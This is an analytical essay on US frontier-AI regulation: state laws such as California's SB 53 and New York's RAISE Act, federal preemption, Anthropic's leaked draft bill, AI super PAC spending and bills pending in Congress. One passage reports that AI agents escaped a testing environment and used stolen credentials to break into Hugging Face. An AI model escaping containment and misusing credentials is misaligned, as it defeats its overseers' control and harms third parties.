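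Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more enthusiastic and describes SB 53's regular updates and reports as a "continuous feedback loop" between developers and regulators. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That endorsement carries some weight because the institute is a free-market think tank.

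### How New York's law moved toward California's

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and an early version also required outside evaluation of models. Before signing the bill in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with legislative leaders, which the legislature would pass separately. The changes brought the act into line with much of SB 53. KPMG's list of the amended law's provisions includes no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

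Hochul's changes did make the two laws more alike, but by weakening New York's. She kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and higher fines for repeat violations, but gave up the power to stop a release, the provision that would have constrained developers most. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found a similar pattern elsewhere. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

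Trump's order probably had little to do with these changes. California dropped outside evaluation at least two months before he signed it, and CSIS attributes the change in New York to "fierce opposition" without mentioning the order. The industry seems to have won lighter rules through ordinary lobbying in the state capitals, so its need for preemption looks less urgent.

Some states have also made their rules stricter. Illinois made outside audits mandatory in 2026, and a pending Michigan bill from Sarah Lightner, a Republican, would do the same. States that start from the same text can still add requirements, which a federal ceiling would prevent.

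### One state's rules, and who has the expertise

Perault and Ramaswamy's objection to one state regulating the whole country largely holds for frontier models. All three laws cover any frontier model that operates even partly within the state, and a company is unlikely to manage catastrophic risk one way in California and another way in Ohio. But people in Ohio also benefit if a company's risk framework prevents a cyberattack, and few of them work for a company that has to write such a framework.

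The laws are also too similar to make much of a patchwork. They share their main definitions, so a developer can write one framework for all three states. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk, meets every deadline. KPMG suggests that laws like these could become a national standard in practice even if Congress does nothing. CSIS thinks Congress should learn from the states' experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle.

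The case for federal control is stronger on expertise. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics argued in *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025) for much the same split as a16z, with federal standards for the underlying models. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Neither agency is an obvious choice to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and state officials usually cannot see the classified intelligence that might help them decide.

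Federal testers are better placed than states to test AI models, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CSIS reports that the White House considered a mandatory review after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities in April 2026, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary one. Companies can therefore legally refuse federal testing, but they can be sued for ignoring California's SB 53.

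State rules and federal testing can also work together. The states mostly require a developer to assess its own models and explain how it did so, which takes less expertise than testing the models themselves. All three laws let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict. The expertise argument supports a stronger federal regulator, but it gives little reason to abolish the state laws before one exists.

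Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that most state AI laws have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) put the total at around 100 measures in 38 states in 2025, and only California's and New York's laws that year dealt with frontier models in this way. Someone worried only about catastrophes could accept a federal law that overrode nearly all the other state laws, as long as it kept or improved on the frontier rules.

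Encode has not taken that position. When 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against the moratorium in 2025, Encode publicized their warnings about children online, scams on older people and harm to patients. This makes political sense because the coalition that MacKenzie described in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* included parents, unions and faith leaders, many of whom probably joined because of concerns about chatbots and jobs rather than bioweapons. Their support also helped save the frontier laws. That support might be harder to keep if Congress offered to preempt only frontier rules and left the rest to the states.

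### What the laws cost and achieve

Nobody appears to have measured what SB 53 costs companies or whether it has changed how they behave. Public Citizen says there is "zero evidence" that state rules impede innovation, and that the rules steer innovation in better directions. Its statement gives no data, and a lack of evidence that rules do harm is a poor basis for the second claim. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53 could expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance burdens. The worry about secrets looks overstated, because companies can redact what they publish, and the incident reports and risk assessments they submit are exempt from California's public records law.

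The extra cost is probably small for the largest developers. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 leading AI companies committed to assess and reduce severe risks and to publish how they do it. These are the central duties in SB 53. CSIS also finds that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, so a company that sells in Europe has already done much of the work.

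The same facts suggest that the laws have not much changed how carefully companies behave. The laws are more useful for holding companies to their promises when competition gets fiercer, because companies are most tempted to drop a voluntary promise when keeping it would put them at a disadvantage.

One prominent accident has occurred since SB 53 took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. SB 53 did not prevent this, but it is mainly a disclosure law and could hardly have been expected to. It is also unclear whether the break-in met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The case gives reason to doubt that transparency is enough, but it does not support removing the transparency requirements.

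Better evidence should start to arrive in January 2027, when California is due to begin publishing yearly summaries of its incident reports, with the companies' names removed. The Illinois audits, which start a year later, should show more because an outsider will check whether each company follows its own framework.

### Republicans, attorneys general and the public

Republicans are divided over preemption. When House leaders tried to add it to the defense bill in late 2025, Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the move, according to The Washington Stand. So did Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who said that "federalism must be preserved". More than 200 state legislators also wrote to Congress to oppose it. Their objection is about who should govern, so a strong federal safety law would not necessarily satisfy them. The White House has since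 pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

Critics of preemption also claim public support. Weissman says that the public "overwhelmingly favors AI regulation", but he cites no poll in his statement. Even a large majority for regulation would not show that people oppose preemption, since someone can want strict rules and want Congress to write them. A poll question about stopping states from protecting children would probably get a very different answer from one about replacing 50 sets of rules with a single set.

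State attorneys general have repeatedly opposed preemption. In November 2025, the California Attorney General told congressional leaders that using the defense bill to preempt state authority over AI would undermine the federal system. On September 24, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa sent Congress a joint letter. Most are Democrats, but Oklahoma's Republican attorney general also signed.

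They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led incident responses that make their findings public, and safety decisions made by experienced people free of pressure to maximize profit. They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). Finally, they demanded that Congress preempt no state laws and let state officials enforce the federal ones.

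The attorneys general concede in their letter that state laws are not enough. They wrote that they were already using state law against frontier developers but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters", as quoted in ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They want Congress to add to state laws. Under their terms, a frontier developer would have to meet federal standards and any stricter state ones, and a state attorney general could sue it for violating either.

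## Anthropic's position, the super PACs and the bills in Congress

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has supported state AI safety laws while much of the AI industry has campaigned to override them. It has never opposed federal preemption outright. Since 2025 it has accepted that Congress could replace some state laws with a good enough federal law, and its requirements for that law have mostly become stricter.

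### What Anthropic wants in return for preemption

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in a New York Times article in June 2025 because he thought it was far too blunt. He proposed a federal transparency standard, which could supersede state laws.

At that time Anthropic also wanted little more than transparency from the states. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed the worst ones. He argued that disclosure would at least produce evidence for better laws later. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 for this reason.

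By the time he wrote the essay, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the essay, set out a framework for a federal law. Large developers would have to test their models, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator and protect their models from theft. The government could block a dangerous model. Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law was "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". Even then, states could still legislate on anything outside the specific safety functions the federal law covered.

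The announcement does not mention Trump's order, but its condition conflicts with the order, which told the Task Force to challenge state laws even though Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

The White House has accused Anthropic of wanting rules that favor itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That is a good answer about start-ups, but it doesn't rule out a narrower kind of self-interest, because a company that already publishes safety reports gives up little by supporting a law that makes its large rivals publish them too.

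### The leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time safety advocates, who thought the draft was too weak, accused the company of self-interest.

The draft would require independent evaluators to check developers' models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

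To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to meet thresholds that Anthropic took from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But California uses those thresholds to define the risks a company must assess and report, a much less drastic use than deciding when the government may act.

Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

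The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, including most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It would leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court to restrict a frontier model would probably be harder than under existing law. The Commerce Department could not later set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules once the state laws were gone.

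Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on company security and on the risks from models that escape containment or automate AI research. But Anthropic's June framework was stronger on evaluators. It called for standards for evaluators and a system for rating them and assigning them to companies, which The Decoder described as a way to prevent developers from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. On this point, the draft did not meet the condition Anthropic had set for preemption four months earlier.

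Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a starting point for discussion and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length. Cimino said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He conceded that the existing wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. He said the draft included preemption partly because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that does not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

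Cimino defended involving a court in blocking models, as a guard against abuse of power, and compared it with emergency orders on workplace safety. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that workplace accidents do not threaten permanent loss of control over the future. He added that under workplace law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants the same for AI, with the model taken offline first and the argument in court afterwards. Cimino's comparison seems to support a faster procedure than the one critics found in the draft.

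Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse. Hashim describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch", and an administration with the power to halt models quickly could use it to punish a company for its politics. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing would address much of that fear and still let the government act in time.

Anthropic has also sometimes favored more state regulation than its rivals. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the company disagreed with other large developers over a Massachusetts proposal to require independent evaluations of catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic probably supported the proposal, in which case its own draft would have overridden the kind of state law it was supporting.

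On November 30 Amodei moved further from the draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a federal law, including evaluators embedded in companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further "in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption, but he did not say where. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

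### Two election networks

The same disagreement continued in the 2026 congressional elections, where two networks of super PACs supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

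Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, was formed a few months later to counter it. Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go to elections. That condition matters less than it may seem, because a gift for a group's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

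AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the cycle. Some accounts give a figure of $250 million, but that includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts at $170 million. For example, the $64 million spent to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate was crypto money, so it is not evidence about the fight over AI preemption.

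Leading the Future copied its strategy from the crypto industry, which built a large fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who favored regulation. Such a fund can work without winning many races if it makes other politicians afraid of becoming the next target.

### The New York primary

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, which made him an obvious target. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

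Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a prominent opponent but did not gain an ally. Public First outspent it by almost two to one and lost. The result is poor evidence of what voters think about AI regulation, because they had no clear choice between regulating AI and leaving it alone, and they may have preferred Lasher for unrelated reasons.

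The race could still have frightened other legislators, though if so, it was probably because of the attacks on Bores rather than the vote. State lawmakers who want to run for Congress now know that writing an AI safety law may attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. They also know that the other network may spend even more to support them, and that the winner of this race ran on AI safety.

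### What the November results can show

After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become.

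Backing candidates in safe seats makes a super PAC's record look better than it is. According to White, crypto's main super PAC won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An AI network could similarly claim a high success rate by giving modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway.

Fortune found that most Republicans supported by either network lost in the closest races. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republicans it supported also did badly.

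A Democratic wave explains much of this. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. A wave strong enough to carry a Senate seat in South Carolina would have beaten many Republicans whatever their views on AI. Isolating the effect of AI money would require comparing similar Republicans in similar districts with and without it, and there were too few competitive races to do that well.

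Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. This is stronger evidence of hostility to the industry, because the measures were about AI infrastructure rather than a candidate. But it is weak evidence of voters' views on preemption, since someone can object to a nearby data center and have no opinion on whether Sacramento or Washington should regulate frontier models.

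The results show that $79 million did not buy the industry dependable allies in close races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How the federal bills treat state law

Trahan and Obernolte's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred state rules for AI development for three years. It would also have required outside audits of frontier developers and protected whistleblowers, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

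The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It dropped the general ban but would give federal law precedence over state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the bill as displacing new state laws, while Hashim says it would also override existing ones, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

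In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that combined preemption with tougher federal rules. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

By early December, the three main bills on frontier AI had all dropped the preemption of stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The table shows the change, with Anthropic's draft for comparison.

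| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Effect on state law | Main federal safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June | Bars state rules on AI development for three years | Mandatory outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | July | Overrides frontier rules on audits, incidents and disclosure | Licensed evaluators; power to suspend models |
| Anthropic's draft | October | Overrides the same kinds of rules; states may not suspend models over catastrophic risk | Unlicensed evaluators; blocking only through a court |
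| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | November | Keeps stronger state laws | Independent evaluators; power to block models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | December | Keeps stronger state laws | Federal approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | December | Keeps stronger state laws | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards |

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and letting the Commerce Department's AI center limit how fast a company's models improve. The department could issue emergency orders to halt a model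 almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. State laws would matter a great deal in that interval because SB 53 is already in force.

Congress may not have to choose between strong federal rules and state ones. The SAFE AI Act has the strongest federal safeguards of the six proposals and still leaves stronger state laws in place.

But they may be harder to pass. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three December versions. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking. The White House framework asks Congress for preemption, so Trump might veto a bill without it. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again.

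### Who decides which law is "more protective"

If Congress passes a floor, the courts will decide which state laws are protective enough to survive, unless the statute gives that job to an agency. A developer could refuse to comply with a state law and argue preemption when the state's attorney general sued, or it could sue first. The Justice Department could also sue. A federal floor might therefore help the Task Force, which currently has no federal AI statute to enforce against the states.

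Congress could model an AI law on federal health privacy law, which overrides conflicting state rules unless they are "more stringent". The Department of Health and Human Services has defined that term in regulations, and courts apply the definition to particular state rules. An AI law could similarly let the Commerce Department define which state laws survive. But Trump's order told the department to list "onerous" state AI laws, so states might not trust it to write a generous definition.

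The definition would need to specify whether courts compare whole laws or single provisions. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would be weaker than the federal one, but the state's whistleblower protections might be stronger. A court comparing provisions could strike down the deadline and keep the protections, while a court comparing whole laws might have to uphold or strike down both.

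Some provisions would be hard to rank even one at a time, such as a requirement for a quick, short accident report and one for a slower, full report. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by preserving all state safety laws except those that make it impossible to obey the federal law, since a court can apply that test without deciding which law protects people more.
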